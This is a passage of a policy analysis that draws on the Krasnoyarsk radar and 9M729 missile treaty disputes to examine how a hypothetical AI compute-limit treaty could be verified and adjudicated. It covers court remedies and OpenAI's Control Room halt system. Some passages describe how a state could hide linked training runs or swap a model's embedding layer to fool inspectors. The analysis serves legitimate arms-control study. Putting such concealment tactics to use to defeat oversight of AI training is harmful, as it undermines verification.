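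The visitors' evidence helped counter the accusation of a nationwide defence, which would need radars able to survive the start of a war. But it hardly affected the simpler accusation, because an early-warning radar in the interior was illegal however thin its walls were. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, an editorial in the same newspaper, the Los Angeles Times, noted that Americans had known for some time that the radar was the wrong kind for tracking satellites, and that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally.

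The words "at this time" also raise the legal question of when an unfinished radar counts as deployed. Article VI banned the deployment of a misplaced early-warning radar, but the treaty did not define that moment. A training treaty that banned only finished models would have the same gap. The MIRI draft avoids it by limiting the training run, so A breaches the treaty when the run passes the limit, even if A never completes the model.

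### From denial to admission

Soviet officials had already conceded the point privately. In an internal note of December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, the Communist Party arms expert Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because it faced inward. In October 1987, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the American secretary of state that construction would pause for a year. Reagan pointed out to Congress that the remaining work was indoors, so it would be hard to tell whether the builders had stopped.

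A month later, in a memo held by the National Security Archive, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, six senior officials proposed bargaining over the radar instead of admitting a breach. They wanted both sides to drop their complaints because they believed new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the same article by standing outside American territory. Washington said it was only modernising older radars. As a last resort, the officials would offer to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years.

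Moscow made a similar offer publicly in July 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. The United States refused to make concessions in return for the Soviets correcting a breach, and a review of the treaty that August ended without agreement. Washington then considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The choice was awkward because, according to an internal paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, the government might look weak if it declared a breach and then did nothing about it.

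In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to take the radar down without conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that in October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament the radar was "an open violation". Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. Americans saw the first signs of dismantling in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

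The admission proved Washington right about the early-warning radar, but not about a nationwide defence, which Soviet officials denied even in their private memo. In the same report as his finding on Krasnoyarsk, Reagan repeated the accusation about Soviet nuclear tests, which held up much less well when the Office of Technology Assessment examined the evidence. A tribunal therefore could not have decided either case on Washington's general reliability, and on Krasnoyarsk it would not have needed to. By 1984 the satellite pictures, the map and the treaty text made a strong case that judges could have checked without Soviet help, provided Washington was willing to show them the pictures.

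### The two-step tests of the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whatever warheads they carried. Missiles for ships and aircraft remained legal, and since developers often test those from land, the treaty made room for such tests. In the text at the Reagan Library (1987), Article VII sets these conditions for a cruise missile, which flies like an aircraft for most of its journey:

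- The missile is not meant for use from the ground.
- It takes off at a test site from a fixed launcher that serves only for tests.
- Observers can distinguish that launcher from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

Satellites can help to check the launcher. The first condition concerns a plan, which they cannot photograph.

On 30 November 2018, Daniel Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had used this rule (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He said Russia began developing the 9M729 secretly, probably by the mid-2000s. Its engineers first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. The long flights would have been legal for a naval missile, and the short ones for a short-range missile on land. Together they gave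 Russia a ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also testing permitted missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had expected those tests to provide cover.

Russia could not have defended the missile by pointing out that it had flown only short distances from the mobile launcher. The treaty defined the range of a new type of cruise missile as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, but it defined the range of a new ballistic missile as the longest distance flown in any test. The cruise missile rule is an early answer to the problem of elicitation, because the negotiators agreed in advance on the conditions for measuring what a missile could do. A treaty on AI abilities would need an equally definite rule, but running out of fuel has no obvious counterpart for a model that keeps improving with better software.

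### Russia's denial and the display of 2019

The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. It gave Russia the names of the companies involved, the internal name of the launcher's chassis, and a history of the tests with their coordinates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The United States did not publish the test history. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the Obama administration released no decisive evidence partly because of the two-step method, under which no single flight would have proved the case.

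Russia denied any breach and asked how Washington had detected the tests. According to Russia Matters, it also made accusations about American drones and rocket tests, and Russian analysts objected to a naval launcher that the United States had installed on land. In November 2017 an American official publicly named the missile, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until then, by Coats's account, and it now said that the range was legal. It never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

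In January 2019 the Russian military showed journalists and foreign officers a launcher and what it described as the missile's launch canister. A general said the missile could fly 480 km, slightly less than an older model, because its warhead was heavier. The United States did not attend, arguing that nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. It gave notice of withdrawal in February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

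New evidence appeared six years later, in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine in recent months. Another Ukrainian official said there had been 23 launches since August, and a military source said that a missile fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 km. Reuters also saw pictures of fragments marked "9M729" from that strike.

If the report of the October flight is correct, the missile flew two and a half times the 480 km that the Russian general had given as its maximum range. Ukraine has an interest in accusing Russia, but outsiders can examine marked fragments. Missiles built in 2025 might carry more fuel than those Russia tested before 2015, so the flight does not strictly prove that Russia breached the treaty while it was in force. It does make the 480 km figure hard to believe, especially since Russia had never explained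 the long test flights.

### What the two commissions could do

Each treaty had a commission in which the two governments could discuss complaints. Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the Standing Consultative Commission could consider ambiguous situations, agree on procedures for destroying forbidden equipment, and discuss amendments. The two sides provided information "on a voluntary basis". The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met at either side's request to resolve questions of compliance and agree on improvements to the treaty.

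Neither commission had judges or independent investigators, and neither could order a government to produce a document. The American and Soviet delegations had to agree on any result, so the accused side could prevent a finding by continuing to disagree.

The ABM commission had some success with smaller complaints. In 1979 the Carter administration told the Senate that, for each complaint raised there, either the Soviet Union had stopped the activity or later information had removed the concern. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, replied that Carter's officials had resolved complaints by accepting violations. He also told the Los Angeles Times that the commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", whereas the problem was violations. The radar's history partly supports him. The Americans raised the radar in the commission without result, and Soviet officials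 proposed in their 1987 memo to leave the other American accusations to the commission so that they would not disturb a summit.

The INF commission met about the 9M729 in November 2016 and again in December 2017. The Congressional Research Service reports that the first meeting brought no progress. Such a commission can help when a state has made a mistake or the text is unclear, since it lets the state correct its conduct without public embarrassment. It can do little about a state that knows it is in breach and denies it. The two-member Council in the MIRI draft could deadlock in the same way if one member were the accused.

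No court could rule on either dispute, because neither treaty referred disputes to one, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Both treaties let a state leave with six months' notice if it judged for itself that "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". The United States used that right to leave the INF Treaty in 2019. It had left the ABM Treaty in 2002, long after the radar dispute ended, because it wanted to build missile defences.

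### Inferring purpose from design

The radar's design was good evidence because its purpose determined its shape, and the Soviet Union could not have changed the direction an 86-metre antenna faced without rebuilding it. The design of an AI data centre is much weaker evidence, since A's sites would look the same whether the chips were training a protein model or a language model.

The cables between the sites would not help B much either. Suppose the sites trained one model with 70 billion parameters and wanted to send all 140 gigabytes of its weights in one minute. They would need a connection of:

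140 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 19 gigabits per second

Data centres commonly have faster connections for ordinary business, so A would not have to lay a special cable that a satellite or an inspector might notice.

The size of a model's vocabulary is a better counterpart to the antenna's tilt. The language model Llama 3 has a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, while a protein model can manage with about 30, one for each amino acid and a few markers. Vocabulary size determines the size of the model's first layer, so inspectors could read it from the dimensions of the weights without learning anything else about the model. If A's "protein model" had room for 128,000 tokens, A would have to explain why. It might honestly answer, for example, that the model also processes scientific papers. The judges would then face the same problem as at Krasnoyarsk, where the design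 served both the declared purpose and another one.

A could disguise a model much more easily than the Soviet Union could disguise a radar. The largest Llama 3 model of about this size stores 8,192 numbers for each token, so its first layer contains:

128,000 tokens × 8,192 numbers ≈ 1.05×10^9 parameters

That is only 1.5% of 70 billion. A could store the layer in a separate file and show inspectors the model with a smaller layer in its place. The altered model would work badly, so inspectors should run it on protein data as well as measure it.

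### Steps that look lawful one at a time

The 9M729 dispute resembles B's complaint more closely than the radar dispute does. Washington had to show that the missile on the fixed launcher was the same as the one on the mobile launcher, much as B has to show that the same weights passed through several runs. In both cases the accused can admit every event and dispute only whether the same missile or the same weights were involved.

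But the connection has a different legal effect in the two cases. The exception for fixed launchers never covered a missile meant for use on land, so if Coats was right, the first long flight was illegal when it took place, and the later flights only revealed the breach. A's linked runs would form what international law calls a composite act, with no breach until their total passed the limit. Evidence of A's original plan would therefore help B less than evidence of Russia's plan would have helped Washington, because a plan to use the missile on land made even the early flights unlawful.

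The INF exception also shows why it is risky to make an exemption depend on a state's intentions. Russia could claim the exception for each long flight, and nobody could refute the claim until the missile appeared on a mobile launcher. If a training treaty exempted scientific models, A could train a large model under the exemption and later adapt the weights to another purpose. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring states to declare a model's intended use before training, and by ending the exemption if anyone trains the weights further for a different use.

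Also, under Article VII of the treaty, if one ground-launched missile had a forbidden range, every missile of the same type counted as forbidden. Washington therefore had to prove the forbidden range only once for the whole type, not for each missile Russia built. A training treaty would need a similar rule for copies of a model, or A could demand separate proof for every copy.

### Evidence that the accuser keeps secret

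A tribunal hearing the missile case in December 2018 would have had little public evidence beyond an American account of the flights and a Russian denial. Coats described the pattern of the tests but did not release the flight data or explain how American agencies had collected it. NATO's foreign ministers accepted the accusation that month, but they were allies of the accuser, and their governments could see intelligence that the public could not. Judges with only the published material could hardly have found the breach proved to a demanding standard, even though the accusation was probably true.

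Judges could have used the coordinates that Washington gave Russia to request Russia's own records of flights at those places, and Russia's refusal to discuss them would then have counted against it more than a general denial. B could likewise use its secret evidence as a lead, by naming the site and hour of an alleged transfer of weights.

B could also copy the American decision to publish the missile's name. Publishing it led Russia to acknowledge the missile for the first time and revealed little about how American agencies had watched the tests. Suppose B's whistleblower knew that all four runs shared an internal project name. If B published that name, and A first denied the project existed and then had to admit it, the judges would have a reason to doubt A's other statements. The name would not prove that the runs shared weights, and if only a few engineers knew it, A might identify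 the whistleblower.

### What inspectors would have to examine

The ban in the INF Treaty had no end date, but the right to inspect missile bases lasted only 13 years. Each side could make 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five:

(20 × 3) + (15 × 5) + (10 × 5) = 185 inspections

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Russia began testing the 9M729 in the late 2000s. Longer inspections might still have missed the missile, because inspectors mainly counted missiles and launchers at sites on an agreed list. But a treaty on AI training needs inspections that last as long as the ban even more than the INF Treaty did, because a state can start a prohibited run on chips it has used lawfully for years.

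The 1987 visit to Krasnoyarsk and the 2019 display near Moscow shared a weakness: the host decided what the visitors saw. To settle the 9M729's range, experts would have needed to measure its fuel tank and engine or watch it fly until the fuel ran out. They would also have had to choose the missile themselves from an operational unit, because Russia could otherwise have prepared one with a smaller tank.

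A tour of A's four data centres would be a similar display. The visitors could confirm that the chips were working, which A already admits, but they could not tell whether the runs were linked. To find out, they would need checkpoints and logs that A had committed to during training, rather than ones it chose for the visit.

### Where the comparison fails

The Soviet Union took years to build its radar, so the United States could discover it late and still object before anyone had used it. A's runs took 12 days each, or 48 days in sequence, and a model is ready for use as soon as its training ends. Six years of argument would achieve little if A could use the model, copy it and replace it with a better one in the first few months.

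The radar and the missile also left evidence that Moscow could not easily remove. The radar was still standing in 1989, where the satellite had found it. A useful missile force required factories, launchers and trained units, and each missile Russia fired could leave fragments in another country. After a training run, by contrast, the chips are used for other work and the data centre looks as it did before. A can delete its files and keep a copy of the weights elsewhere, so the judges might have nothing to inspect while the model remained in use.

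In one respect, though, files are better evidence than hardware. A missile recovered in 2025 may differ from the one Russia tested ten years earlier, and nobody can be sure how much. If A had deposited a checkpoint with a neutral custodian during training, experts could examine exactly the same weights ten years later.

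## Rulings that come after training has ended

If A had deposited its checkpoints, judges could still establish years later what its chips had computed, but by then it would be too late to stop the training. A ruling's effect therefore depends on how quickly it comes and on the treaty's provisions for models that already exist.

### How long each step takes

One of A's runs takes 12 days, and four in a row take 48. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical run for a general-purpose model takes two to six months. Under the MIRI draft, A would have five days to answer B's complaint, but the Council would have no deadline for ruling on it.

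The International Court of Justice (ICJ) works on two timetables. It can order provisional measures, which protect the rights in dispute until judgment, within weeks. The judgment itself takes years:

| Case | Filed | Decision on provisional measures | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States | 9 April 1984 | 31 days later | 27 June 1986, after 2.2 years |
| Bosnian genocide | 20 March 1993 | 19 days later | 26 February 2007, after 13.9 years |
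| *Pulp Mills* | 4 May 2006 | 70 days later (refused) | 20 April 2010, after 4 years |

Suppose A does its four training runs one after another and B goes to court on day 15. An order 19 days later would arrive on day 34, four days after the total passed 10^24 FLOP, and could still prevent the last two weeks of training. If the four sites did the runs in parallel, all training would have ended on day 12, before B filed.

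A larger site could leave even less time. With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, A would reach the limit in:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 FLOP per second) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

Even if B complained in the first minute, A would finish two days before its answer was due. A run of several months gives a court more time, so emergency orders are better suited to the largest runs than to runs just above a low ceiling.

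### What provisional measures require

In the *LaGrand* case, Germany sued on 2 March 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The next day, the Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day. In 2001 the Court held that such orders are binding and that the United States had breached this one. The Court cannot enforce them, however. It may report a disobedient state to the UN Security Council, but *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* notes that it rarely does.

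Verfassungsblog (2025) lists five conditions for an order. Applied to B's request, they are roughly these:

- The Court appears at first sight to have jurisdiction.
- The rights that B claims are plausible.
- The measures B wants have a link to those rights.
- Without the measures, B's rights could suffer harm that no judgment could repair.
- That harm could happen before the judgment.

Failing the first condition can end a case. In March 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity in genocide in Darfur, but the Emirates had opted out of the Genocide Convention's court clause. In its order two months later, the ICJ (2025) said it was "deeply concerned" about the human tragedy in Sudan, but that the basis of jurisdiction limited what it could consider. It refused the measures and removed the case from its list. B's case would fail for the same reason if A had opted out of the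 training treaty's court clause.

The plausibility condition has become more demanding. According to *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice*, the Court at first asked only whether the claimed rights might exist, but later also asked whether the accused state's conduct might breach them. B could use the treaty text to show that its rights might exist. To show a possible breach, it would need some evidence that the runs were linked, such as the whistleblower's account.

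Whether B can show harm and urgency depends on what it asks for. If A deletes a checkpoint or publishes the weights, no judgment can undo it. B would find it harder to show that another week of training would do irreparable harm, since A could delete the resulting model later. B would have to argue that A might copy the model first.

A could also avoid an order by promising to keep its logs. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito, and Mexico asked the Court to protect the building and its archives. Ecuador promised to protect them, and the Court found no urgency. In an opinion published by the ICJ (2024), one judge called the conditions for an order "certainly cumulative" but denied that a request must always be rejected when one of them is unmet. A's promise would be legally binding, but B would have no inspector on site to check that A kept it. B should ask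 for the promise to include hashes of every file.

### What the Court could order

An order to preserve evidence would be the easiest to obtain, because A would only have to store some data. In January 2020, the Court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence related to alleged genocide against the Rohingya. A similar order against A could cover logs, checkpoints, training data and the seeds that generated the starting weights. It would help B even if A disobeyed, because A could no longer describe a later deletion as routine.

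The Court has also ordered a state to seal electronic data. In December 2013, Australian agents took documents and data from the office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia. The following March, the Court ordered Australia to keep the material and any copies under seal until further notice. The Court could likewise order A to seal its weights. Australia kept the sealed material itself, but a neutral custodian would be safer for weights.

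The most drastic order is to halt training. Ukraine sued Russia on 26 February 2022, two days after the full-scale invasion began, and asked the Court to order an end to it. Russia did not attend the hearing on 7 March, and the Court ordered it to stop on 16 March, according to PastPaperHero's *Allegations of Genocide (Ukr. v. Russ.), Provisional Measures*. Russia kept fighting. The order rested on Ukraine's claims about the use of force, and in February 2024 the Court decided that it had no jurisdiction over those claims. A tribunal that halts A's run on a first look at the evidence could likewise find two years later that it had no power to hear the claim.

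### The technical side of a halt

Once A decides to obey, stopping the chips is quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring program sends the job's identity number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model blocks the request unless the job still has permission. The delay comes from stored permissions that have not yet expired. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all such requests.

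This shows that a developer can build a fast stop into a large research operation, and that the legal procedure is the slow part of a halt. It does not show that a court could stop an unwilling state, because OpenAI controls the switch. The system also blocks requests for model output, which reinforcement learning needs constantly, so that kind of training would soon stall. Pre-training mostly does not need this output, so A would have to stop it through the software that assigns chips to jobs.

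Article IV of the MIRI draft requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it, without the need for a court ruling. The run may resume only with the technical body's approval. This rule helps when a company has broken the limit without its government's knowledge, but it does not lead to a halt when the government itself is responsible or believes that its four runs are separate.

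Halting a lawful run delays it but loses little completed work, because training can resume from the last checkpoint. At the earlier estimate of $400,000 per run, computing at each of A's sites costs about $33,000 a day. Halting all four for 19 days would cost about $2.5 million if the chips sat idle, and less if they did other permitted work. At the same rate, halting a run on 100,000 chips would cost about $3.3 million a day, or nearly $5 billion over the four years that *Pulp Mills* took. The run could also lose its commercial value, since a model finished four years late would be obsolete.

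A halt should therefore expire after perhaps 30 days unless neutral experts find signs of a link. The treaty could also make B promise to pay A's losses if the claim fails, as English courts commonly require of a claimant who wants an injunction before trial. This would discourage a state from using complaints to slow a rival, though a rich state might be willing to pay.

### Whether the breach continues

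Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility distinguishes completed acts from continuing ones. A completed act breaches an obligation when the state performs it, even if the effects last. A killing, for example, is complete when the victim dies, although the loss is permanent. The International Law Commission's examples of continuing breaches include unlawful detention and unlawful occupation of territory.

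Training fits the second description better, because Article IV of the MIRI draft forbids states from conducting oversized runs, and A stops conducting one when the chips stop. The model is a lasting effect of the breach. Article I also forbids states from deploying superintelligence, but the draft's assumption about A's aim does not make an ordinary protein model a superintelligence. B could point to Article XV, which requires a state leaving the agreement to become unable to deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds". A would reply that this duty applies only to departing states.

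The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem by banning possession as well as production. A state that keeps a forbidden stockpile is in breach every day it does so, no matter who made the weapons or when. A training treaty could forbid states to keep, copy, use or transfer the weights from a prohibited run. It would need an exception for older models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty should also protect a hospital that had downloaded A's model in good faith, perhaps by giving it some months after the ruling to switch models.

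The orders judges can make depend on whether the breach is continuing or over. A state must end a continuing breach, so under a possession ban, state A would have to give up the model. If the breach is over, state A owes reparation, which starts with restoring the earlier situation where possible. Deleting the model could count as restoration, but state A could object that the burden of deleting it was out of all proportion to the benefit, for example if hospitals already relied on it.

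Whether the breach ended with the training run also affects what B may do while it waits for a ruling. International law allows a state to answer a breach with countermeasures, which are peaceful steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement. Under Article 52 of the same Articles, B must suspend its countermeasures once the breach has ceased and the case is before a court that can issue binding rulings, unless A obstructs the proceedings in bad faith. If training was a completed act, A could end B's countermeasures by finishing its run and appearing in court. B could continue them if keeping the weights was also a breach.

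### Remedies against a finished model

**Deletion** is the obvious remedy, and national regulators have ordered it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had built from the photos of users it had misled. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Inspectors in A's data centres could get stronger evidence than a sworn statement by checking the hash of each file and watching A erase it, but they could not prove that no other copy existed.

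Nor would deletion remove what A had already taken from the model by distillation. Suppose A had saved 300 million tokens of its answers, roughly a gigabyte of text. Training another model with 70 billion parameters on them would take:

6 × 70×10^9 parameters × 3×10^8 tokens ≈ 1.3×10^20 FLOP

An order to delete a model should also cover its saved outputs and any models trained on them. Inspectors would have little chance of finding them all, partly because the MIRI draft requires no report of training runs below 10^22 FLOP.

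Under **custody**, a neutral body holds the weights and A gives up its own copies. Inspectors can verify that the sealed copy is intact, but not that it is the only one. Custody is still better than deletion while an appeal is possible, because the experts keep their evidence and A can get the model back if it is found lawful.

**Limits on use** might allow A to run the model only for medical research. Inspectors could enforce this at monitored data centres, and outsiders would notice if A offered the model to the public. Secret use on a small scale would be harder to detect, because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen of these chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for nine copies of A's 140-gigabyte model. Serving millions of people would take far more chips, so the remedy mainly restricts the scale of use.

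**Surrender of chips** is the easiest physical remedy to verify. Article V of the draft requires states to register the chips in their larger clusters, with serial numbers where available, and to update the register at least every 90 days. When a state destroys chips, inspectors watch and the technical body receives a certificate. A's 4,000 H100s would be worth about $125 million at 2025 prices. Surrendering them would leave A's model untouched but make another large run harder, provided A had no hidden chips.

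**Compensation** leaves a bank record that shows whether A has paid, but B's loss is hard to value. International law provides compensation for damage that can be valued in money, and an increased risk of catastrophe has no market price. Calculating the sum can take longer than reaching the first judgment. The Court found Uganda responsible for unlawful acts in Congo in 2005, then set compensation at $325 million in 2022. A treaty could instead fix a charge for each unit of computation above the limit, so that calculating the sum would require only the FLOP total.

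**A bare declaration** that A broke the treaty needs no verification afterwards. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, and France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years but let both leave early. By the time arbitrators ruled in 1990, the three years had expired, so they did not order France to send the agents back. They declared that France had breached its obligations and treated the publication of that finding as satisfaction for New Zealand. They also recommended a fund to promote friendly relations, with $2 million from France. If A's model has already spread beyond recovery, a declaration may likewise be the only remedy that judges can be sure of delivering.

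### Why agreements may weaken as compute grows

Waiting for a ruling is riskier if the accused state could soon gain a decisive lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem with two countries that pause the development of more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Both keep acquiring chips, and their compute doubles every six months.

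If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model. If it complies for 12 months first, it needs only 8.6 months, and after 24 months only 5.7, because it has more chips by then. The gap in ability looks the same throughout, but the leader has less and less time to respond.

Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to comply. Each outcome has a value to a country, in arbitrary units: 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for secretly breaking out and winning the lead, and 1.0 for an open race. If inspectors find a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only 1.0. With *m* findings per month on average and *w* months in which to respond, the chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−m×w). Compliance is at least as attractive as cheating if:

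m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

Gan also sets a monitoring cost of 27 units per finding per month for each country. Neither country would accept a cost above the 1.5 units it gains from restraint compared with a race, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer self-sustaining.

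| Assumption | Last month in which both would comply |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The response takes an extra month | 14.8 |
| The response takes an extra two months | 10.9 |

Each row changes only one assumption. Equal safety research helps because it makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable.

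The last two rows show what would happen if the leader promised not to restart until a tribunal had ruled. The window at the start is 12 months and the countries need 6.9 months, so any procedure longer than about five months would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. An emergency order could come in time, but a judgment that took four years would be too late.

The exact months deserve little weight because Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the value each country places on survival and control. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in its own baseline a follower that overtakes the paused leader still fails to reach the final level of ability first. Open racing remains a possible outcome even when cooperation could work. Every finding in the model is true and public, so the countries never have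 the dispute that A and B are having. False alarms or long arguments over evidence would make cooperation harder to sustain. The direction of the result is more robust. If chips accumulate during a pause, the same secret project takes less time later.

### Acting before a ruling

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows Protective Actions on credible evidence, including sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Milder measures should normally come first, but the article makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". When a run can finish in 12 days, B could call almost any suspicion time-sensitive.

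Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states would consider such attacks anyway, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the rules. But B decides first whether its own action meets them. If A disagrees, it might strike back before the Council has reviewed anything.

The article also invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Many states reject that reading. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack 12 days later.

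The case for force is strongest during training. A strike on day 5 of a 12-day run could prevent the model from being completed. By day 20, the weights would be stored elsewhere and would survive a strike on the chips, though losing the chips might hinder a second run or large-scale use. B therefore has a reason to act before it is sure, and A, expecting this, has a reason to train faster or in secret.

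Iraq also shows that a government may act before inspectors finish their work. On 7 March 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. Their own investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had not revived its nuclear programme.

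A quick halt or a sealed copy of the weights would give B some protection while the judges decide the case, and so weaken its argument for using force. This works only if A obeys within days. A treaty could require both steps after a credible complaint, before anyone decides who is right, and could treat a refusal as a separate breach that B can prove immediately.

### What a late ruling can still change

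Many governments would hesitate to punish A on B's word alone, and a neutral body's finding gives them a reason to do so. States parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights four years after some of the attacks that led to the decision. Sanctions on A could still restrict its access to chips for the next run, even if they could do nothing about the first model.

A ruling would also settle questions that will arise again. If the judges decided that a run continuing from another run's weights is part of the same run, B would not have to argue the point again, and developers could plan around it. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar produced no such rule in the six years between the radar's discovery and the Soviet admission, because no judge ever interpreted the exemption for space tracking. Some rulings on AI will be out of date when they arrive. A finding that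 a model was dangerous in 2026 might mean little by 2030, but a decision about shared weights would remain useful for as long as developers train models by adjusting weights.

If A is innocent, a late ruling may matter more to A than to B. A could recover its sealed weights, claim compensation for the halt and demand an end to sanctions. Its scientists could publish results that other countries had refused to accept. For A to get these remedies, the tribunal has to say whether the evidence disproved B's case or merely failed to prove it. A ruling that the evidence was insufficient would leave A under suspicion, but a finding that all four runs began with random weights would show that none had continued another.
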